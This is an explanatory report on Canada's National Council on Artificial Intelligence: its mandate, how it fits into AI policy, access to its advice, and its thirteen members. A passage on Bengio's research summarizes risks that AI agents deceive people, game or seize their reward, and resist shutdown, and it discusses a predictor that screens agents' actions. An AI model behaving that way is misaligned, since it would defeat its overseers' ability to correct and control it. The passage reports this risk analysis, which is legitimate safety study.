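# Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence: mandate, members and early criticism

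## Canada's AI policy before the council

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence is a 13-member body that advises the Canadian government on AI for All, the national AI strategy. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026 and announced the council's members on 2 October.

### Who does what in Ottawa

Canada's federal government follows the British model, in which the prime minister chairs a cabinet and each minister answers to Parliament for a department or a field of policy. Two offices serve the prime minister directly. The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) is his political staff. The Privy Council Office (PCO) is a department of the permanent public service that supports the prime minister and cabinet and coordinates work across departments. Both are involved in the National Council. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active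 role' in new AI advisory* (2026) quotes a PMO statement on how Carney will shape the agenda. A small team in the PCO supports the members, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), in effect the industry ministry, leads on AI. Until 2025, the industry minister was also responsible for AI in cabinet. After the April 2025 election, Carney gave that responsibility to Evan Solomon, Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's analysis of the strategy. Mélanie Joly holds the separate post of Minister of Industry.

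### The 2017 strategy and its three institutes

Canada's AI policy began early, with a focus on research. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (now a member of the National Council) and Richard Sutton had done much of the groundwork for modern AI at Canadian universities, and the government wanted to keep people like them in the country. In March 2017 it proposed $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). (All sums are in Canadian dollars.) The money went through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organization funded by governments and private donors. CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* describes the strategy as the world's first national AI strategy.

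The strategy centred on three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, in Edmonton. CIFAR used part of the money to fund research chairs, which attract leading scientists to Canadian universities and support them there. CIFAR says the program now supports more than 125 researchers across the three institutes.

In a second phase, from 2021, the stated purpose shifted to getting firms to use AI. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists $443.8 million from the 2021 budget and a further $174 million from the autumn 2024 economic statement, under the headings of commercialization, standards, and talent and research. Research still received a large share of the money. The largest sum that ISED itemises is $208 million over ten years for CIFAR, compared with $60 million from the same budget to help the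 three institutes turn research into commercial products.

The government later conceded that the results were uneven. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which sets out AI for All, described Canada as a world leader in research but reported that only 12 percent of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

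Neither phase of the 2017 strategy put legal duties on the companies that build or deploy AI. The government of Justin Trudeau, Carney's Liberal predecessor, tried to impose such duties with Bill C-27, introduced on 16 June 2022. The bill combined the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) with a consumer privacy law and a tribunal to help enforce that law.

Under AIDA, anyone responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was "high-impact". If it was, they would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of harm or biased output, and to monitor whether people followed those measures and whether the measures worked. But the bill did not define "high-impact", as McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law* points out. The government was to do so later by regulation, so members of Parliament had to debate these duties without knowing which systems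 they would cover.

The government proposed an AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce the act. According to ISED's *Bill C-27 summary*, the commissioner would have monitored companies' compliance and ordered outside audits in support of the industry minister, whose department also promotes the AI sector. The act would also have made it a crime to use unlawfully obtained data to develop AI, to recklessly deploy a system that poses a risk of serious harm, or to deploy one with fraudulent intent to cause substantial economic loss.

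The government itself came to accept that the draft needed work. In a letter to the House of Commons committee studying the bill, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), then François-Philippe Champagne, recalled that he had already named areas for amendment after hearing from stakeholders and opposition members. The amendments marked up in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) tie "high-impact" to a system's intended uses and define a "general-purpose system" as one that people can use in many fields, including fields its developers never had in mind. ChatGPT, which fits that description, had come out five months after the bill. The marked-up text defines harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual, so damage to an election, for example, would not clearly have counted.

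The bill progressed slowly and never got out of committee. The House approved it in principle at second reading on 24 April 2023, in two votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The committee then held 34 meetings on it between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024, according to the list in the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). On 6 January 2025 the Governor General accepted Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament, which ended the session. The committee was then partway through its clause-by-clause review, according to Gowling WLG (2025). Prorogation kills every bill still under consideration, and a government that wants one back must begin again at first reading, as the law firm Blakes (2025) explained.

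AIDA lapsed because the prime minister whose government had sponsored it ended the parliamentary session, not because a vote defeated it. His successor's strategy took a different approach. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie and Blakes who analysed AI for All in 2026 expected bills on privacy and online harms, but not a new comprehensive AI law.

### The consultation of October 2025

In September 2025 Solomon promised a "refreshed" strategy by the end of that year, The Logic reported. He appointed a temporary AI Strategy Task Force of 28 experts and opened a public consultation that ran from 1 to 31 October.

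More than 11,300 people and organizations replied to the consultation, making it the largest in the department's history, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). About 83 percent answered as individuals. Just over half called themselves interested Canadians, 19 percent represented business and 13 percent were academics or researchers. The online form had 26 questions and drew some 64,600 answers, fewer than six per respondent on average. ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers by theme and sentiment, and human reviewers checked the output.

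Respondents were split between those who expected productivity gains and those who feared for jobs, privacy, creative work and the environment. Many warned of an AI bubble. Respondents asked for independent audits, risk-based certification and penalties for companies that break the rules. ISED summarized the responses as a call for a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach".

While the process was still running, more than 150 people and organizations signed an open letter asking Solomon for more time, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey, and some of them went on to organize their own "People's Consultation on AI," according to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa wrote that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and wondered how many more submissions a longer window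 would have brought in.

ISED published its summary on 2 February 2026, and BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that it was unclear who held the views in it or how many people did. Without numbers, readers of the summary can't tell whether a recommendation came from most respondents or from a few. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* links to a dataset, which may let outsiders do some of the counting.

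The government had also decided on the direction before anyone replied. It asked how to accelerate safe adoption, scale up Canadian AI companies, strengthen sovereign infrastructure and build trust, skills and safety. The focus areas did not include whether adoption should go faster at all.

### AI for All

The strategy came out about five months after Solomon's deadline. The government had previewed its six pillars in April 2026, and Carney presented the full strategy on 4 June at Toronto General Hospital. The plan covers more than $2 billion in spending, some of which ministers had already announced (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026).

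Three aims organize the plan, with two pillars under each.

| Aim | Pillars | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy | Privacy and online safety laws, AI safety research |
| | 6. Building trusted partnerships and global alliances | Technology alliances, shared standards, trade |
| Opportunity | 2. Empowering Canadians | AI training, work placements, language and culture |
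| | 3. Powering AI adoption for shared prosperity | Help for smaller firms, AI in public services |
| Sovereignty | 4. Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation | Computing, data, researchers |
| | 5. Scaling Canadian champions | Growth capital, government purchasing |

Carney explained the first aim in his launch speech, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy* gives in full: "We will protect your data, your privacy, and your children." That describes pillar 1 well, but it barely covers pillar 6, which concerns Canada's trust in its allies and devotes much of its text to opening foreign markets to Canadian firms.

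The argument linking the three aims is that Canadians will benefit from AI only if businesses and the public adopt it, and that they will adopt it only if they trust it. Opportunity and sovereignty are then meant to keep the benefits in Canada. ISED writes, "Trust makes adoption possible." It cites a comparison of 47 countries by KPMG and Melbourne researchers, in which Canada ranked 42nd for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy. ISED concludes that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints".

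Other figures in the same document fit that conclusion less well. Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37 percent, so many Canadians apparently use a technology they do not much trust (the two rankings cover different sets of countries, so the comparison is loose). Among firms that have not adopted AI, 78 percent told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. ISED fairly calls this a "translation problem" rather than resistance, but if so, safeguards alone will not persuade those firms to adopt AI. Trust may still matter a good deal for hospitals, banks or public services, where a bad decision by an AI system can do serious damage, but it looks incomplete as a general explanation of why Canadian businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

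The government wrote "a commitment to dynamism" into the strategy and promised in the conclusion that it "will continue to review and update this plan", but it set no date there for a first review and named nobody to carry one out. In October Carney asked the National Council to advise on the strategy's "evolution", and ISED now describes the council's role as helping to inform the "continued evolution" of AI for All.

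## What the council was asked to do and who decides

No statute created the National Council or defines its job. Its mandate consists of a few sentences in the launch release of 2 October, some of them in a list of "quick facts" below Carney's statement. Parts of the wording are ambiguous, and no fuller version of the mandate had appeared by 6 December 2026.

### The mandate, phrase by phrase

According to the first sentence, the council's subject is the "evolution" of AI for All, including "accelerating adoption, fostering national champions, and building sovereign AI infrastructure".

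Adoption means the use of AI by businesses, which the government wants to raise from 12 percent of firms to 60 percent by 2034. The word "accelerating" implies that adoption should speed up, an assumption also built into the 2025 consultation. Carney made the same assumption when he said in the Prime Minister of Canada's release that the council will advise on "how to most effectively deploy AI in Canada", which includes managing the risks. Members could still argue that the 60 percent target is a mistake, since it is part of the strategy they advise on, but nobody has asked them to do so.

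A national champion is a domestic company that the government helps grow large enough to compete abroad. Under AI for All, that help includes a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, through which the government may take equity stakes in AI firms. The release leaves open whether advice on champions would be only general, such as how the fund should choose its investments, or would also cover particular companies, including ones in which members have a stake.

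Sovereign AI infrastructure means data centres, cloud services and networks for AI that operate under Canadian control and law. ISED left much of this undecided in June. It promised a public supercomputer, but the government was still finalizing partnerships for large data centres, with a proposed 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030. ISED also adopted a "build-partner-buy" approach, under which Canada will build key capabilities at home whenever possible and otherwise work with allies or buy them on the market. Someone has to choose among these options case by case, and outside advice could help.

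The second sentence is a request for advice on AI safety, the protection of democracy and how to make sure that "all Canadians prosper from AI". Unlike the first, it doesn't mention the strategy. This could be an invitation to go beyond AI for All, perhaps even to propose the kind of general AI law that lapsed with Bill C-27, or it could be an afterthought. ISED keeps the split in its own description of the council, which gives adoption, champions and infrastructure as examples of the strategy's "goals" and then lists safety, democracy and prosperity in a separate sentence.

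The strategy is more specific on some of these subjects than on others. It assigns $50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies AI risks and evaluates models. On democracy, it promises to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference but names no specific measure. On prosperity, it aims for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 but doesn't estimate how many jobs will be lost, an omission that Global News lists in *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

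The quick facts add another list, which includes economic competitiveness, AI adoption, government transformation, talent, research and sovereign infrastructure, but not safety or democracy. "Government transformation" extends the council's job to how the government uses AI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*, reported that the PMO expects advice on the technology's role within the public service. Patrick Pichette, who recently became head of a new federal agency, Digital Transformation Canada, sits on the council ex officio, presumably because of that post.

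Members will also advise on "cross-cutting issues affecting the implementation and evolution" of the strategy, so they can comment on how departments carry out the plan as well as on what it should become. They could, for example, advise on support for small firms that want to adopt AI. The strategy includes a $500 million financing program at the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, and another $500 million for an AI program run by the regional development agencies. The two programs differ in form but are likely to serve many of the same firms, and neither the bank nor the agencies can reorganize the other's program.

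The government wants the council to "help connect public and private stakeholders" and help generate partnerships and initiatives, as well as give advice. A member could do what the release describes by introducing a company to a department, without anyone writing a recommendation or a minister making a decision. Such work may be valuable, but it would leave much less of a record than a report.

The English release has the council "advise" on the strategy, while the French version, the Premier ministre du Canada's *Le premier ministre Carney lance le nouveau Conseil national sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), has it formulate "recommandations". A recommendation is a proposal that a minister can accept or reject, while advice can be as informal as a remark in a meeting. If the French wording is more accurate, the council should produce proposals that people can later compare with what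 the government did. This small difference is weak evidence of the council's role, though, because the French text also uses "conseils" (advice) and a press release is not a legal instrument.

Neither of the two main sentences mentions privacy or international alliances, though AI for All covers both. The phrase "cross-cutting issues" is broad enough to include these topics if Carney or the members want to discuss them.

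### Carney's role in the agenda

In a statement to The Canadian Press (via BNN Bloomberg) on 5 October, the PMO said Carney "will play an active role in setting the council's agenda", particularly in areas where departments' mandates overlap. Its reason was that government action "must match the speed of AI". It also promised an "all of government" approach.

Overlapping mandates are a good reason for such a council to report to the prime minister. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the government set up in 2019, advises the industry minister as well as the government as a whole, according to ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The industry minister can act on its advice within one department, but has to persuade colleagues with their own budgets and priorities if an idea also needs health data, a tax change or defence purchasing.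 The prime minister chooses the cabinet and can tell two ministers to settle a dispute. If the National Council convinces Carney of something, he can take it up with several departments at once.

The council has no power to carry out its own advice. It can't make federal regulations, which are made by cabinet, a minister or a regulator under the authority of an act of Parliament. It can't spend public money on a program, because that requires funds approved by Parliament. Ministers don't have to follow its advice. According to the release, ministers and departments remain accountable for policy decisions and for carrying them out.

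This partly answers a question that Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised in June. He told Global News that he could not tell from the strategy whether Carney, Solomon or a group of ministers was in charge of delivering it, or whether they had an expert group to support them. The government now has an expert group, which is not in charge of delivering the strategy. But the release refers only to "responsible ministers" and does not specify which minister is responsible for which part of the plan, so it is still unclear who must answer for a task that falls between two departments.

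The government also describes the council's advice as "independent". Carney's part in setting the agenda doesn't directly contradict this, because members can answer his questions however they like. But whoever chooses the questions also has a large say in what the council never discusses. A prime minister who wants faster adoption might ask how to reach 60 percent and never ask which uses of AI the government should restrict. His influence depends largely on whether members can add items themselves, which the PMO's statement leaves unclear because it gives him an "active role" but not sole control.

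Because the council reports only to the prime minister, its influence also depends heavily on how much of his limited time Carney gives to AI. No statute requires the council to exist, so he or a successor could let it lapse without asking Parliament.

### From a question to a decision

AI for All leaves open at least one decision that would suit the council well, the choice of a second "AI mission". These missions are projects with measurable targets that bring researchers, companies and governments together. AI for All commits $200 million to the first, in health care. More will follow in other priority sectors, but ISED did not say which comes next. The remaining candidates are energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. The council could take up this choice, since its mandate mentions "AI-focused missions".

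According to the Prime Minister's Office, Carney will have a say in what goes on the council's agenda. It is not known whether Solomon, the minister for AI, can also propose items, or whether the public will ever see an agenda.

The council's 13 members have been publicly named, but there is no public account of how they will deliberate. They may vote, seek consensus, or each give Carney their own view. They could easily disagree on a choice between farming and manufacturing. A single agreed recommendation would hide that disagreement, while a paper setting out the options and the objections to each would show it. It is also unclear who will take part. The release mentions convening "international experts", who could be some of the members or guests.

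The size, budget, head and tasks of the PCO team that supports the members are not public. Such secretariats typically write background papers, take minutes and draft the advice. If this one does the same, its officials will influence what members read before a meeting and the advice Carney reads afterwards. In October 2026, AI by All sent the members, care of the PCO, an open letter on the council's composition and governance titled *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*.

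ISED says the National Council will "build on, rather than replace" the 2019 council and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises on risks from AI systems. If either of those bodies preferred a different mission from the one the National Council recommends, someone would have to reconcile the two recommendations or choose between them. The PCO would be a natural choice, but the government has not described a procedure.

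Hemmadi reported that the council will advise the prime minister and the federal government, so its advice goes to Carney, the ministers concerned or both. The council could give that advice in a formal report, a letter or a conversation, and the form will affect how much of it anyone can later reconstruct.

A minister, most likely Solomon, would take a proposal to cabinet in the usual way. If the mission needed new money, the finance minister would have to find it and Parliament would have to approve it. Any of these people could change or drop the council's idea. No published rule requires them to reply to the council or explain why they rejected its advice.

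Once the mission is running, the responsible minister answers for it in Parliament. Council members don't have to, although a parliamentary committee could invite them to testify. If the advice stays private, members of Parliament will have to question the minister without knowing whether the council recommended the mission, opposed it or never discussed it. A minister could also defend an unpopular choice by claiming the council's support, and outsiders couldn't check the claim.

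### Missing rules and access to the advice

The federal government makes many appointments by order in council, a formal decision that cabinet makes and the Governor General signs. The order can set a member's term and pay. The government's descriptions of the National Council don't mention one, but it may still exist, because the Privy Council Office keeps these orders in a separate database and few of them make the news.

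The council's terms of reference, the document setting out its purpose and working rules, had not appeared by 6 December either. ISED's web page on AI advisory bodies directs readers to the terms, membership and meetings of the 2019 council but not to those of the new one. None of the 13 listed members has the title of chair. Carney may plan to run the meetings himself or to pick a member later. There is no public information on how long members will serve, whether they will be paid or how often they will meet, and no known commitment to publish agendas, minutes or advice.

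Some of this is normal for a body two months old, and the government could fix most of it by publishing a page or two on its website. The length of members' terms may matter most for independence, because if members serve only as long as Carney wants them, they have a reason to avoid telling him things he would rather not hear. For everyone outside the government, the most important question is whether the council publishes its papers, because otherwise they have to request them under access-to-information law.

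That law gives the government considerable room to refuse requests. Section 21 of Justice Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) lets the head of a government institution withhold records containing advice or recommendations developed "by or for" an institution or a minister. It also covers accounts of consultations or deliberations in which public servants, ministers or ministers' staff take part. A council paper written for Carney looks like advice for a minister, and minutes of a meeting that he or PCO officials joined would probably count as an account of deliberations.

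However, the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Exemption from disclosure* explains that institutions can choose not to use this exemption, which is meant to protect the government's inner decision-making. The PCO could therefore release the council's advice. ISED's *Meeting summaries* already summarizes the 2019 council's meetings from November 2021 onward, so advising ministers does not require complete secrecy.

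The Act also contains an exception that could help people who request the council's papers. Under subsection 21(2), the exemption does not apply to a report by a consultant or adviser who, at the time of writing, was neither an officer or employee of a government institution nor on a minister's staff. Most council members work outside the federal government, so the PCO might find it harder to withhold a formal report from them than a summary by its own officials. Pichette complicates this argument because he heads a federal agency and would presumably be a co-author. The exception would not help with cabinet papers, which the Act excludes for 20 years, so if officials copied the council's advice into a memorandum to cabinet, requesters could not obtain that copy during that time.

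In practice, institutions tend to withhold too much. Information Commissioner Caroline Maynard told a House of Commons committee during the last Parliament that the provision on advice "gets overused" and that some documents are released completely blacked out, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In those cases, her office orders the institution to release the factual and statistical parts. She had also recommended that the Act list the kinds of information the exemption doesn't cover, as Ontario's equivalent law does. Someone who requested a council paper on the second mission might therefore receive the figures on each sector with the recommendation blacked out.

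By 6 December 2026, nine weeks after the launch, no news report or federal web page had recorded a meeting of the National Council or any advice from it. The members may have met in private, since no known rule requires the PCO to announce meetings.

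## The thirteen members

The launch release of 2 October names the members but does not give their jobs. Riehl (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, lists a job for each member, but for Fidler, Thomas and Vachon lists only jobs they had already left. Biographies from employers and public institutions fill some of the gaps.

| Member | Current post | Field | Expertise |
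|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management; co-founder of Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up program, and of the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners | Economics | How AI changes firms' costs and decisions |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit AI safety lab | Computer science | Deep learning, risks from advanced AI |
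| Sanja Fidler | Chief executive of Veeda AI; University of Toronto professor | Computer vision | Simulated worlds for training robots |
| John Graham | President and chief executive of CPP Investments | Pension investing | Large, long-term investments |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University | Law and economics | Design of regulation |
| Jordan Jacobs | Managing partner of Radical Ventures | Venture capital | Financing AI companies |
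| Eric Lamarre | Senior lecturer at MIT Sloan; special adviser to McKinsey | Management | AI in large companies |
| Valérie Pisano | President and chief executive of Mila | Research management | Running an AI institute |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senator for Quebec | Politics, data analytics | Digital campaigns, government priorities |
| Jody Thomas | Senior adviser at Counsel Public Affairs | National security | Defence, intelligence, running departments |
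| Louis Vachon | Chair of BCE and Bell Canada; operating partner at J.C. Flowers | Banking | Running a large bank |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare | Internet services | Building a global technology company |
| Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | Chief executive of Digital Transformation Canada | Technology, finance | Technology management, venture capital |

### Careers behind the titles

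Fidler changed jobs weeks before Carney named her. She joined the American chip company Nvidia in May 2018 to head a new research unit in Toronto, and announced in August 2026 that she was leaving, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Star researcher Sanja Fidler raises over US$90M for world model startup*. Her new company, Veeda AI, is developing world models, which are AI systems that simulate how a physical environment responds to an action. Robots can practise in these simulations without damaging anything. Radical Ventures, Jacobs's firm, is one of Veeda's two named backers, according to BetaKit's *Former Nvidia lab leader Sanja Fidler launches Veeda AI to tackle world*. Fidler also helped found the Vector Institute and holds a research chair under the federal AI strategy.

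Hadfield has worked both with AI companies and with those who want to regulate them. She was the first director of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. She is now a part-time visiting researcher at Google and a professor at Johns Hopkins in the United States, according to *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* (Dino, 2026). She remains a faculty member of the Vector Institute.

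Lamarre spent more than 30 years at the consulting firm McKinsey, where he ran the Canadian business and led the technology and AI practice in North America. MIT Sloan's profile *Eric Lamarre* also lists board seats at two professional services firms, WSP and NTT Data, and at two ventures in industrial robotics and AI. He teaches a course on AI for senior executives and co-wrote *Rewired*, a book on how companies can reorganize around technology. His clients were mostly Fortune 500 companies, but AI for All puts much of its adoption money into smaller firms, some of which may have no technology department.

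Vachon was chief executive of National Bank of Canada from 2007 to 2021 and is now an operating partner at a private equity firm, according to J.C. Flowers' *Louis Vachon*. He also chairs BCE, the parent of Bell Canada, one of the country's largest telecoms. He had served on BCE's board for three years when the company announced that he would become chair in May 2026. He knows finance and telecommunications, both of which sovereign AI infrastructure will need.

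Graham's organization, CPP Investments, invests the money that the Canada Pension Plan does not need for current pensions. The federal government owns it, but it operates at arm's length and is required by law to seek the best return without undue risk of loss. Graham can tell Carney what would make a Canadian data centre or AI company attractive to a very large investor, but he can't direct pension money to national champions just because the government wants him to.

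Pisano runs Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded and one of the three at the centre of the 2017 strategy. She knows how such an institute recruits people and works with companies. Zatlyn helped found Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and protects them from attack, so she has practical experience running networks that many other businesses depend on.

Three members come from government or politics. Thomas was a career public servant. According to Royal Roads University's *Jody Thomas*, she served as Commissioner of the Canadian Coast Guard, then as deputy minister of defence, the department's top official, and finally as national security adviser to the prime minister until she retired in 2024. She now advises a public affairs firm and, according to Counsel Public Affairs' *Jody Thomas*, sits on the board of Electra Battery Materials and on Carney's council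 on Canada–US relations. Her experience is most relevant to the AI council's task of protecting democracy, because national security advisers deal with intelligence on foreign interference.

Pitfield comes from politics and business. The biography published by the Prime Minister of Canada describes him as the founder and former chief executive of Data Sciences, a data analytics and campaign strategy firm, and as a long-time investor in young technology companies. He then served as Carney's principal secretary, one of the most senior jobs in the PMO, and advised on AI among other subjects. In a July 2026 release, Carney announced that Pitfield would join the Senate, the appointed upper house of Parliament, and that non-partisanship would no longer be a criterion for new senators.

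Pitfield's closeness to Carney makes it harder to describe the council's advice as independent. He knows what the prime minister will listen to, which is useful to the other members, but Carney could hear from his former aide without a council. Pitfield no longer depends on Carney for a job, though, because senators can keep their seats until they are 75. He will also be able to vote on any AI bill that reaches the Senate.

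Pichette now holds a government post as head of Digital Transformation Canada, but his background is in business. He was Google's chief financial officer and later a partner at Inovia Capital, a Canadian venture capital firm.

### What members have argued

Bengio has probably written and said more about AI policy than anyone else on the council. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He has since concentrated on AI's dangers. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence backed by some 30 countries. In March 2025 he also became chair of the federal government's AI safety advisory group. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*, noted that Bengio had already called on governments to do more to prevent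 catastrophic outcomes. In February 2024 he urged the House committee studying Bill C-27 to get an AI law in place quickly.

Bengio's main concern is AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. He and several colleagues explained the risks in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Developers train AI models partly by having them imitate human writing and partly by rewarding them for good results. Humans try to stay alive and sometimes deceive each other, so a model that imitates them may do the same. A model may also find ways to earn rewards that its developers never intended, and it could even try to take control of whatever determines the reward. Almost any long-term goal is also easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off. Developers can correct a weak agent with these tendencies, but they might be unable to stop one that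 is more capable than they are.

Bengio's alternative, which the paper calls "Scientist AI", is to build systems that are safe by design rather than train agents first and restrain them later. One part of the system would generate theories to explain data. Another would use these theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could help scientists understand a disease, for example, or screen an agent's actions. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

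The proposal has some weak points. Someone could turn an accurate predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, so its safety depends partly on who has access to it. Customers also want AI that does work for them, so a system that only answers questions may struggle to compete with agents. Using the predictor as a guard avoids having to compete with agents, but someone still has to set the limit, and companies will be tempted to turn off a guard that blocks too many harmless actions.

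If Bengio is right, the government should care about the kinds of AI that businesses adopt, as well as how many adopt it. Under the 60 percent target, a firm that uses AI to forecast demand counts the same as one that lets an AI agent manage its accounts.

Fidler, like Bengio, wants AI to contain a good model of the world, but she wants to use it to train robots that act, while he wants it to answer questions. Their positions don't necessarily conflict. Fidler argues that it isn't safe or economical for robots to learn by trial and error in real life, so her simulations could make robots safer. But Bengio's argument would still apply to a robot once it was working in the real world, particularly if people gave it broad goals and little supervision.

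Hadfield's best-known policy proposal concerns who should do the regulating. Government regulators often lack the technical knowledge and the speed to keep up with AI companies, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody else. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a system between the two:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
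2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. The law requires AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and takes away the licences of those that fail.

Competition should push the private regulators to find cheaper and better ways to supervise AI. It could also push them to be lenient, since the companies they supervise are their customers. Credit rating agencies had much the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities for the banks that paid them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators. That is plausible for frequent harms such as errors in medical scans, which show up in statistics. It is much less plausible for the rare disasters that worry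 Bengio, because a bad regulator could go years without a visible failure.

The scheme would also need an act of Parliament to require companies to buy oversight. AIDA would have given the government some of the necessary powers, but it lapsed. Hadfield can raise the idea under the council's request for advice on safety, but it would be a large addition to Carney's strategy, while an idea for faster adoption would help him carry out the existing one.

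In 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly also called for a more modest measure, a national registry of large AI models. Developers would have to tell the government which models they were building and provide basic information about them. Officials can't supervise models they don't know exist, and a registry would be much easier to set up than a market of licensed regulators.

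Agrawal approaches AI as an economist. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), he and his Toronto colleagues Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI as lowering the cost of prediction. Prediction means using known information to infer what is unknown, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or what a scan shows. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the things used with it become more valuable. For prediction, these include data and human judgment about which outcomes matter.

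The three economists' second book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), is more relevant to the council because it explains why adoption can be slow. It compares AI with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved some money on power. The large gains came decades later, when they put small motors on individual machines and could redesign the factory around the flow of work. Similarly, a company can add AI to one task and gain a little, or reorganize around cheap prediction and gain much more. Reorganizing is slow and expensive, and it often takes power from people in the company who can resist it.

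This theory helps explain why most Canadian firms without AI see no benefit in it for their goods or services. If a tool only slightly improves one step of an existing process, they may be right. The government's target counts any firm that uses AI in production, so Canada could reach 60 percent through thousands of small additions and still see little growth. As a member of the 2025 task force, Agrawal recommended that the strategy include "moonshot" projects, which fits his view that the large gains come from changing whole systems.

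The comparison with electricity is limited because much AI is software that a firm can start using the same day, without rebuilding anything. Changes that took factories decades could therefore take offices a few years. Some systems can also write text and code, which most managers would find hard to think of as prediction. The broader point about reorganization still holds despite both objections.

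Jacobs has made his case for Canadian capital mainly by raising and investing it. Radical was an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and in the self-driving vehicle company Waabi. Radical is now raising a US$4 billion fund for later-stage companies, as Hemmadi reported when Carney named the council. The rationale for such a fund is that a start-up can find its first few million dollars in Toronto or Montreal, but a company that trains large AI models soon needs hundreds of millions. If only foreign investors can provide that much, they gain influence over where the company grows and who buys it.

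US$4 billion is about C$5.5 billion at the exchange rate in BetaKit's report on Veeda, or eleven times the government's planned Canadian Tech Growth Fund. The public fund could therefore do little by just adding to what private investors already provide. It might matter more if it backed companies that private funds avoid, or attached conditions such as keeping the head office in Canada. Jacobs knows this market better than most officials do, but he also has an interest in how the government enters it.

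Capital alone does not make a company Canadian, either. Radical also helped lead the founding round of Discovery Loop, a science start-up led by Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean. A venture fund has to seek good returns in any country, while a national champion policy favours domestic companies. The two goals only sometimes overlap, as they do in firms such as Cohere.

### Three ways to count the council

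The council can be described, with some support, as either a group of researchers or a group of business people. Fidler, for example, is both an associate professor at the University of Toronto and the chief executive of Veeda AI, so anyone sorting the members by main post has to choose between the two. BNN Bloomberg introduced her as a professor, while Hemmadi called her a chief executive.

| Group | With Fidler as a professor and Thomas as an official | By current main job |
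|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 5: Agrawal, Bengio, Fidler, Hadfield, Pisano | 4: Agrawal, Bengio, Hadfield, Pisano |
| Finance | 3: Graham, Jacobs, Vachon | 3: Graham, Jacobs, Vachon |
| Business and consulting | 2: Lamarre, Zatlyn | 4: Fidler, Lamarre, Thomas, Zatlyn |
| Government and Parliament | 3: Pichette, Pitfield, Thomas | 2: Pichette, Pitfield |

On the first reading, researchers form the largest group. On the second, they tie with business and consulting, unless Lamarre, who teaches at MIT, is counted as an academic. Vachon, who chairs BCE, could move from finance to business, and Graham could move to the state group because the federal government owns CPP Investments. Agrawal is a professor who also co-founded an investment firm. With only thirteen members, reclassifying one or two can change which group is largest.

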